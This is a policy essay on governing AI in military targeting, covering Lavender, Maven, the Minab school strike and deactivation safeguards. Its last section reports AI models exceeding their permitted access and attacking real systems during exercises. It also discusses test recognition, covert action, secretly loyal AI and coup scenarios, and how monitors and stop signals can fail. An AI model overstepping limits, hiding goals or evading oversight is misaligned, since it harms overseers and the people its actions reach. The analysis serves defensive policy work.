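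A Senate committee had already drafted such a law. The committee's text of 10 June would write the existing review process into law and require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene, and a fail-safe that restores manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly contributed the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

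For conventional attacks, the draft repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" without setting a level. A commander carrying out the 30-day order would probably comply if staff watched the fleet and could stop it. The draft's most useful addition is a duty to keep records of the data and logic behind how targets were selected. According to Liang, the draft's passage through Congress was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

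Rules on testing also need staff to carry them out. The committee wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. That year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The Pentagon is setting up an organisation to use drones on a much larger scale. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and each service is to set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January, and that Hegseth could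 delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, but not how much authority a commander may delegate to them. A single command could still improve matters by writing a standard form for standing orders that requires limits on time, area and number of attacks. It could just as easily write a permissive form that every service then copies.

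### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, one explicit limit on AI in American weapons came from a supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

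Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Agencies must make sure no company can disable, significantly change or block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on unless the government approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

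The government reasonably argues that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and that a company able to shut down a system during a battle would endanger the troops relying on it. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own its command software so that no chief executive can interrupt it. But a supplier that refuses in advance to support a use is different from one that can switch the system off later. A developer may also know more than the buyer about when its model fails.

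The phrase "any lawful use" leaves the law as the contract's only limit on delegation. The laws of war, as most states read them, do not require a person to approve each strike. A supplier that accepted the phrase could not object to the standing-order case if the strikes were otherwise lawful.

Anthropic's safeguard would have been a weak substitute for a norm anyway. It applied to only one customer of one company, and the Pentagon could turn to competitors. It also depended on the meaning of "fully autonomous weapons", and the two sides might have disagreed over whether that term covered a model that ran on a server and sent ordinary guided drones to their targets.

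### Britain and China

The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three policy formulas on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 policy statement said this could mean supervising a system in real time or controlling it by setting its parameters in advance, and the second option describes the standing order quite well.

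In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Critics thought this definition was so demanding that it covered only science fiction. Command software that turns "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into tasks for a fleet now comes much closer to meeting it than a loitering munition does. Since 2024 Britain has had a directive on dependable AI that applies throughout its armed forces, so officials can apply it without first deciding whether a program is a weapon.

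China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and its position is known mainly from diplomatic papers. In 2022 it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout a mission, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that lacks one of these features could escape the ban. Staff in the standing-order case can recall the drones, so China could issue the same order without contradicting its proposal.

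None of these American, British or Chinese policies limits how long a standing order may last. All three governments could also truthfully say they support human control.

### What another state could detect

Arms control is easier when the restricted weapons are large and slow to build. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads and inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Each could also use satellites to see the other's missile silos, which take months or years to construct. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under covers that hid their design.

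An inspector who examined the 200 drones and their server would learn much less, because an administrator could switch per-strike approval on before the visit and off afterwards. This would take minutes and wouldn't require moving anything a satellite could see.

A fleet's behaviour in combat gives other states some clues about whether officers approve each attack. If the fleet makes 200 attacks in ten minutes, ten officers would have had an average of 30 seconds for each one. But 200 attacks spread over a day amount to about one every seven minutes, which a small staff can approve. Even a sudden burst proves little, because officers may have approved the targets hours earlier.

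Jamming is a better test of onboard autonomy. If an enemy cuts every radio link and the drones still attack vehicles that have just arrived, the drones are probably choosing targets themselves. The test does not work for the standing order, because drones operating under it receive their targets over a link from the server. Jamming would stop them just as it would stop a fleet that needed an officer's approval.

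The most likely evidence of a breach is therefore a leaked order, a captured server or a witness. These usually emerge after the strikes, sometimes years later.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed a way round some of these difficulties. Their scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

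Applied to the standing-order case, such a system might work as follows:

1. For each attack, the server records the target, the sensor data, the time, and the officer who approved it or the order that authorised it.
2. Each night the server calculates a hash of the day's records, and the state deposits it with an international body.
3. If another state questions a strike, investigators ask for the record and check it against the deposited hash.

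The deposit reveals almost nothing, because the body holds only one code for each day. A more elaborate hash would let the state open one record without opening the others from the same day. If investigators can show that a strike happened and the state has no record of it, the missing record is itself evidence.

The hash proves only that nobody altered a record after the deposit. A dishonest state could write false records from the start, perhaps with a program that enters an officer's name beside every strike. The state would then have to invent believable approval times and keep everyone involved quiet, which is harder than denying an accusation. The records could also expose weak approval by honest states, such as an officer approving 100 targets in three minutes.

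Secrecy is the main objection. A record of why the software chose a radar as a target could reveal how well a sensor works or where a spy was. Governments would want to black out such details, and the more they removed, the less investigators could learn. Governments would also refuse to open records during a war, so investigators could establish responsibility afterwards but could not prevent the next strike.

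Storage would cost very little. If each record included two minutes of ordinary-quality video, records of 6,000 attacks would take up about 450 gigabytes, which fits on one commercial disk. Fitting secure recorders to many kinds of equipment and training investigators would cost more. A drone that chooses its own target may destroy its record when it explodes, unless it can transmit the record first. When command software selects the target, the server can store the record before the drone arrives.

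### Legal reviews and incident reports

States could also exchange the legal reviews they conduct before adopting a weapon. A full review would help an enemy defeat the weapon by showing which objects its sensors confuse, so a short declaration would be safer. The declaration could state the types of target for which lawyers had approved the command software, the longest period they had considered, and whether the software had a mode that did not require approval for each strike.

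Such a declaration would give other governments something specific to compare with later evidence, although it would not reveal which mode a commander had chosen at a given time. The questions might also improve the reviews, because a lawyer who has to write down a maximum period must consider what it should be. Governments would risk little by starting with an exchange among allies, who already share more sensitive information.

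States could start by collecting incident reports domestically. The US Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable of these because they let engineers fix a fault before it causes a disaster. But officers report them only if they do not expect to be punished, and a commander whose career depends on a drone programme has reasons to report a near miss as a success.

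Sharing incident reports with rivals is harder, since a report could reveal a weakness or support a claim for compensation. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for a narrow version in 1972, when they agreed on rules to prevent collisions and dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. They passed incident reports through naval attachés and met every year to discuss them. Neither side had to reveal how its ships worked, and both feared that an accident could start a war. States could make a similar arrangement for cases in which software directs a weapon at another country's forces without anyone intending it. They would report the event, confirm that it was unintended and say whether they had suspended the order, without explaining how the software chose its target.

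## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show about the norms in practice?

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets and people formally approved them, as in the target-list case. The Geneva definition does not cover such software as long as people determine each target, but the laws of war and the Political Declaration do. The United States wrote that declaration, and Israel has not endorsed it. In both wars, insiders have described people approving targets without properly checking the information behind them. There is no public sign that the declaration changed what either country did.

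### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli military system. According to Common Dreams, the army designed Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. Longreads (2024) reports that it marked tens of thousands of people. Abraham's sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian also reported the story (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*), but it relied on the same interviews, so its article does not independently confirm his account.

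These officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check thoroughly why the software had listed a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male.

At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve 1,800 targets in a ten-hour shift, compared with 100 in the target-list case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the investigation also put Lavender's error rate at 10%. If that rate held, the software would have wrongly marked about 180 of the 1,800. Checking the target's sex would catch a few of these errors, but it would miss a male civil servant whose phone records resembled a militant's.

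The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities as targets, rather than people. An earlier +972 report described it as generating targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation, which put its possible output at 100 a day. Ten officers working ten-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of those targets, so the pace alone would not force them to rush. How carefully they checked each target would depend on how many people the army assigned and what it told them to look for.

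The Conversation also describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. A quick identity check is even less adequate for an attack on a home, because an officer who correctly identifies a man as a fighter still has to judge how many other people are in the house and whether the attack would be proportionate.

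The Israeli military replied that the software's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts agree that a human formally decided, but disagree about what the officers did. An army can truthfully report that an officer approved every target even if the officer looked at each one for 20 seconds. Approval records could show which account is closer to the truth, but Israel has not released them.

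If the officers' account is accurate, commanders made the most important human decision before any individual approval, when they let staff adopt the lists without examining the reasons for each name. That is close to standing authority, although officers could still refuse a target, which nobody can do for an individual strike under a standing order. But they had little information that would have given them a reason to refuse. In Geneva in 2026, Israel itself said that a human must exercise judgement in selecting a target, and a glance to confirm that the target is a man hardly meets that description.

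### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that merges intelligence from many sources and helps staff assemble targets. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

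The US used other AI besides Maven. In June the government disclosed in a federal lawsuit that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). The disclosure does not establish whether Grok proposed any targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each depends on how many people are reviewing targets in parallel.

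| Reviewers on duty at any moment | First 24 hours (1,000 targets) | First 30 days (13,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 5.5 hours |

These figures assume that the reviewers never take a break and that each target needs only one reviewer. The real number of reviewers is unknown.

The first-day figures also hold only if reviewers did all the work that day, which is unlikely. US databases had listed many Iranian military sites for years, and planners could have reviewed them before the war. Ten reviewers working ten hours a day for the 30 days before the attack would have had three hours for each of the 1,000 targets. So the number of strikes on the first day does not prove that anyone rushed.

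People who took part provide better evidence of haste. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. Feldstein also pointed out that when one system combines so much of the intelligence, a single design flaw can affect many recommendations.

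### The school in Minab

The first day's targets included the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 people, including more than 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound.

The fullest public explanation comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The school had once been part of the military compound, but by 2017 it had separate entrances and was walled off. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting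 database. In 2026 the old entry was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output included the school as a recommended target for the first day.

The officials blamed poor intelligence, outdated imagery and too much trust in Maven. Some users had expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

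Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed, since nobody built it to check the age of the records it passes on. But the company later added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some errors. So it was possible to build such a check, and the users were wrong to assume they already had one.

The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a reviewer could probably have found the mistake in 14 minutes, or even six, but it seems that nobody was assigned to look.

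The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90% over recent years, and the one at Central Command went from ten people to one. If that one person had tried to check every target on the first day, they would have had 86 seconds for each, compared with 14 minutes if ten people had split the targets. Nobody from any of these teams reviewed the school before the missiles were launched.

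A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found no evidence that the school was being used for military purposes. It considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target reckless rather than merely negligent, because US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's internal records.

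The US government has given several accounts of what happened at the school. In March President Trump blamed Iran, and in June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose. US officials maintain that their forces follow the law of armed conflict.

Much of the evidence remains secret. The Pentagon had interviewed service members by July but released no results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. It has also not publicly answered a March letter in which more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven played. The public therefore does not know who approved the target, how long they spent on it, or what Maven displayed at the time.

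### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

The officials' account of Minab suggests automation bias. Experiments have found the same bias in much simpler tasks. Most of these experiments tested civilians, because armed forces rarely let outsiders test serving targeting staff.

In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how a given image had been marked and decide whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. A robot commented on each choice, and participants could change their minds. They did not know that the robot's advice was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

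The task was unusually hard because participants had only a fleeting memory to compare with the robot's assessment. A targeting officer can check a second source, but the +972 sources said officers using Lavender normally didn't.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The Political Declaration relies on training to counter automation bias, but a short course might turn a sceptical officer into an overconfident one. However, the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone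 through training.

The evidence from real operators comes mainly from accidents. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

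People also make terrible mistakes without much help from software. O'Connor cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. A fair test would compare officers with and without AI advice, using realistic targets and the same time limit. No results from such a test are public for Maven, Lavender or the Gospel.

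### Did endorsing a norm change anything?

Comparing the two countries is the obvious place to start.

| | Israel in Gaza | United States in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Not endorsed | Sponsor |
| 2023 Call to Action | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| What the software proposed | Suspected militants and buildings | Military sites |
| Human approval | Yes, reportedly in about 20 seconds | Yes, time unknown |
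| Main alleged failure | Staff adopted lists without examining the reasons | Staff expected the software to catch old data |

The alleged failures in the two wars are similar, but the targets were different. Israel was attacking individuals in a crowded territory, often in their homes, while most American targets were fixed sites that planners could study in advance. If Americans did spend longer on each target, the type of target could explain that just as well as the declaration.

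Measure G of the declaration calls for training on a system's limits, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, some American users of Maven misunderstood a basic limit of their main targeting tool. The Pentagon also cut its civilian-harm teams while the United States still endorsed the declaration. The endorsement did not prevent either, and no other endorsing state seems to have publicly asked Washington to explain.

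After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Measure J of the declaration calls for this kind of response when a system has unintended consequences. But the report links the changes to the deaths in Minab, and an armed force would have had strong reasons to make them even without the declaration.

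The critics of the strike did not rely on the declaration either. The UN mission relied on the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Amnesty and Human Rights Watch (2026) cited the duty to take feasible precautions. That was sensible, since a breach of the laws of war can be a crime, unlike a breach of the declaration. As a result, the declaration played little part even in a case that its text fits quite closely.

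There seems to be no public case from either war of an officer or government citing a soft norm on military AI to refuse or change a use. The known refusals came from companies, which cited their own rules. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Google had pulled out of Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven system, in 2018 after staff protests. Palantir took Google's place, so Google's refusal did not change the policy.

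None of this proves that the norms had no effect. Much of the declaration was already American policy, so good American practice would not show that the declaration caused it. If a legal adviser cited the declaration to have a target removed, the record is probably classified. Nobody can observe how the same war would have gone without the declaration.

The military's use of AI in an attack can stay secret for years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so nobody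 outside the military could have asked in 2019 whether the commander had relied too much on the software.

The software's own effect on civilians is almost as hard to measure. Shabibi also studied US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. This weakens the claim that such tools make war safer for civilians, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. A study of the Political Declaration would face the same problem, since changes of president, enemy and rules of engagement can easily hide the effect of a voluntary text.

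### Where human approval still mattered

A 2026 incident suggests that requiring approval can still prevent mistakes, even if Minab and the Lavender allegations could make it look like a formality that could be dropped with little loss. US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which cites CNN. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

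A human analyst had also let the error through by passing on what the chatbot produced. The boarding was stopped by a second check, made by people who had time to do it and the power to cancel. If software had held standing authority to send forces after any ship that matched an intelligence report, nobody would have had to look at the cargo again before the forces moved. A single incident cannot show how often such checks work, and CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, but the harm it describes would have been very large.

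When a person approves a strike, investigators also have someone to question. The UN mission's finding of recklessness depended on what the US forces knew about the risk when they directed the strike. In the standing-order case, investigators would have to ask what a commander knew, up to a month earlier, about a target that the software had not yet chosen. The commander could plausibly say that they had not been told about a school.

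Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools that help prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Checking afterwards is essential, particularly in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, where one bad database can produce the same error many times. But it cannot help the people killed by the first mistake, so it cannot replace prior approval.

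It also works best when somebody can act on the answer quickly. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Officers who still had to approve each later strike could have held back other targets with equally old entries that same day, but there is no public evidence that anyone told them to.

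## Would these norms limit an AI system that acts against its operators?

The norms would only partly limit an AI system that acts against its operators, because states wrote them for other failures. In Minab, according to the officials, people trusted software that passed on old information. A system pursuing its own aims would be a different problem, because several of the agreed safeguards work only if the system cooperates with them.

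### The failures that states had in mind

The Seoul Blueprint traces the risks of military AI to design flaws, unintended consequences, bias and misuse, among other causes. The Political Declaration adds automation bias, and the Geneva text covers weapons whose effects people cannot understand in advance. The Pentagon's directive requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties", such as enemy hackers. In each case, either people cause the harm or the system does its assigned task badly.

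Two provisions come closer to covering a system with its own aims. The Geneva measure on mission parameters bars a system from enlarging its task by itself. China's 2022 proposal might cover a fleet that ignored a recall, but only if the fleet also met the proposal's other criteria.

Governments have discussed the risk in civilian settings. In the Bletchley Declaration, adopted at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Some of the many papers that states have submitted on military AI may raise the same worry, but no adopted text seems to include a measure specifically to address it.

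That gap matters less than it might appear, because Measure J of the Political Declaration applies to unintended behaviour of any origin. An endorsing state should therefore respond to a fleet that attacks the wrong targets, whether the cause is a faulty sensor or a hidden aim. The cause matters mainly because it affects which safeguards will work.

### What current AI systems have done

There seems to be no public case of an AI-controlled weapon deliberately working against its operators. The nearest evidence comes from general-purpose models in tests and office work. Two reports from October 2026 are useful, though neither concerns weapons.

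Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. The model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

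These episodes show a model overstepping limits, mostly in the course of a task, and are weak evidence of any separate aim. The same is true of more serious incidents earlier in the year, in which Claude models given hacking exercises attacked real organisations. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models had kept to the exercise task, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden evidence or coordinated with other agents. But Claude Mythos 5 also attacked when researchers edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the situation was real.

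Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for command software, which is ordinarily used to carry out attacks. The standing-order case also depends heavily on software staying within limits while it pursues a task.

The other October report comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They still called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review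 was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

If the risk is low mainly because the current model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model needs a new assessment. Armed forces often keep equipment for decades, so a fleet that is safe with this year's software may not be safe after an update.

### Deactivation

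For deactivation to work, somebody has to notice the problem in time, the signal has to arrive, and the system has to obey it.

Noticing misbehavior, the first step in stopping it, is easier with today's AI systems than it might be. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and records of the models' reasoning, because current systems are still fairly bad at concealment. In one OpenAI case Rein cites, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Drones making 200 attacks a day would make about 20 in that time. A headquarters might react faster, but it would still have to stop the drones after noticing the problem.

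A stop order is a weaker safeguard if it passes through the command software, because the system that people want to stop would have to carry it out. Successful drills would show that the radio and the recall function work when the software follows orders, but they would provide much less evidence about a system that behaved differently outside drills.

A safer design would send the stop signal over a separate link to a simple device in each drone that can disable its weapon. Alternatively, the device could permit attacks only while it received regular renewals from a transmitter that the command software did not control, but an enemy could then stop the fleet from attacking by jamming the renewals.

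Rein applies similar reasoning to monitoring, which helps only if a hostile agent cannot interfere with it. The tools that record and display the agent's actions therefore need strong protection. The same caution applies to approval records, because a deposited hash does not help if the command software writes false records.

### Fixed mission parameters

The rule against a system changing its own mission works only if the limits are stored where the system cannot alter them and the system applies them as the commander meant. How hard this is to guarantee depends on the limit. A clock can show that the 30 days have ended, and a navigation receiver can show that a drone has left the rectangle, although an enemy may be able to jam the receiver or feed it false signals. Deciding whether an object is artillery takes image recognition, which the command software itself performs. A second recognition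 program from another supplier could check the answer, but it would also block some correct attacks.

A system could also work against its operators without changing any parameter. Under the standing order, software with another aim could choose targets badly for a month, wasting drones or leaving the most dangerous launchers alone. Every strike would still fall within the permitted classes, area and dates, and staff might blame the poor results on bad luck or a clever enemy.

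### Testing before use

Measure I of the Political Declaration and the Geneva text both call for testing, on the assumption that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary errors, since software that mistakes buses for rocket launchers on a test range will probably do so in war too.

The assumption is weaker for a system that can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. The company considers it very unlikely that a model has severe hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour. If one did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for misalignment it knows about.

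Military tests may be easy for an AI system to recognise, because a test range has known boundaries and no enemy. An armed force could run the software on live battlefield data, with no weapons connected, and compare its choices with those of officers. This would make the test more like war, but the armed force would eventually have to connect the weapons, and conditions would then differ from the test.

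Engineers can test external safeguards without trusting the AI. They can instruct the command software to send a drone outside its area and check whether the separate device blocks the attack.

### Limits enforced from outside

Caps on area, duration and number of attacks reduce the harm a system can do whatever its aims, provided the system cannot alter whatever enforces them. Suppose a lock on the 200 drones allows 20 attacks in total before a person must enter a new code. At 200 attacks a day, the fleet would need ten codes a day. If the software began acting against its operators just after someone entered a code, it could make 20 harmful attacks before it needed another, compared with the 6,000 attacks the order permits. The person would have to review what the fleet had done before entering another code, or the lock would only slow the damage.

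Norway's argument in Geneva for reauthorisation after a set number of attacks applies equally well to an AI system that acts against its operators. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with separate locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. A ground crew can play a similar part for reusable drones if it has to rearm each one after an attack, since the crew can stop rearming them.

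A cap on the number of attacks does little against a system that needs only one. A single strike on a nuclear-armed state's early-warning radar could be worse than 20 on artillery. Because such radars mostly stay in one place, the lock could also store a map of sites the system must not attack. In the target-list case, the lock has nothing to block until an officer approves an attack, so people would have to check the software's proposals against other sources to catch it misleading the officer.

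The existing norms do not guarantee that limits are enforced outside the AI system. The Geneva text does not appear to require this, so a commander could comply by entering all of its limits in the command software and having a named person sign the order. The Political Declaration calls for "appropriate safeguards", which could include a separate lock, but a government may decide that a software setting is appropriate.

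### Proposals from research on AI and coups

Some researchers want to limit how much military AI any one person controls. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup leader today needs soldiers, who can refuse to take part, but robots that replaced them might obey one person. The study also considers AI systems with secret loyalties, which could pass security tests and act later. It cites experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

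An AI system that is secretly loyal to a person differs from one with its own aims, but both could use their official authority against the people who granted it. The study connects the two dangers because someone might attempt a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, succeed for a time, and then lose power to it.

| Forethought's proposal | Closest commitment by states |
|---|---|
| No single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup | Responsible chain of command, with no cap on the forces under one person |
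| Governments buy military AI from several suppliers | Apparently none |
| Rules require AI systems to follow the law | States must use weapons lawfully, but no rule covers a system's response to an unlawful order |
| Developers audit models for secret loyalties | Testing, legal reviews, and design records that a state's own defence staff can audit |

The largest difference is in the first row. States rely on the chain of command to keep force under control, while Forethought worries about the person at the top of it. In one of its scenarios, a government trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and some of them then carry out illegal orders. A responsible chain of command would not prevent this, because the orders come from the proper source.

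The comparison is a little unfair to the diplomats, because limits on a president's or general's power over their own army usually come from constitutions and national law, and few governments would let other states set them. The laws of war also generally apply to a coup only if it leads to an armed conflict. National policy can even conflict with the proposals. Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping a coup into their government contracts, while Trump's June 2026 memorandum aims to stop suppliers from blocking lawful government uses. A rule that barred only illegal acts might be compatible with both.

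Using several suppliers would also help against a misaligned system. If four separate programs each controlled 50 of the 200 drones, a fault in one would leave the other 150 drones unaffected. But four programs would be harder to coordinate, and they could all fail together if their developers had built them on the same model.

The study assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, and robots that can replace soldiers. A fleet of 200 drones falls far short of that. But Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because they kept other forces from intervening, so a government that waited until most of its army was automated would act too late.

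### Would armed forces do this anyway?

Sceptics can argue that armed forces need no norm to keep control of their own weapons, because a fleet that ignores orders might attack its own side. Nuclear-armed states fitted locks to their weapons without an international agreement on AI, and militaries already supervise almost all the autonomous weapons they use. On this view, misalignment is another malfunction that ordinary military engineering will deal with.

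The argument is strongest for failures that commanders can see. It is weaker for a system that performs well for months, because each good month makes a lock that slows the fleet look less necessary. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious but thinks competition could push them to adopt such systems too early. The proposal to cut the Pentagon's operational testing budget by two-thirds while the Pentagon expands its drone forces makes this concern seem reasonable.

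A shared rule could ease that pressure by making rivals accept the same delay. It would also be somewhat easier to check than a rule on human approval. An inspector cannot tell from a server's settings whether officers will approve each future strike, but could, with the owner's cooperation, test whether a drone's lock blocks a twenty-first attack. The owner could still remove the lock after the inspector left, but altering 200 drones takes longer than changing one setting and involves more people who could report it.
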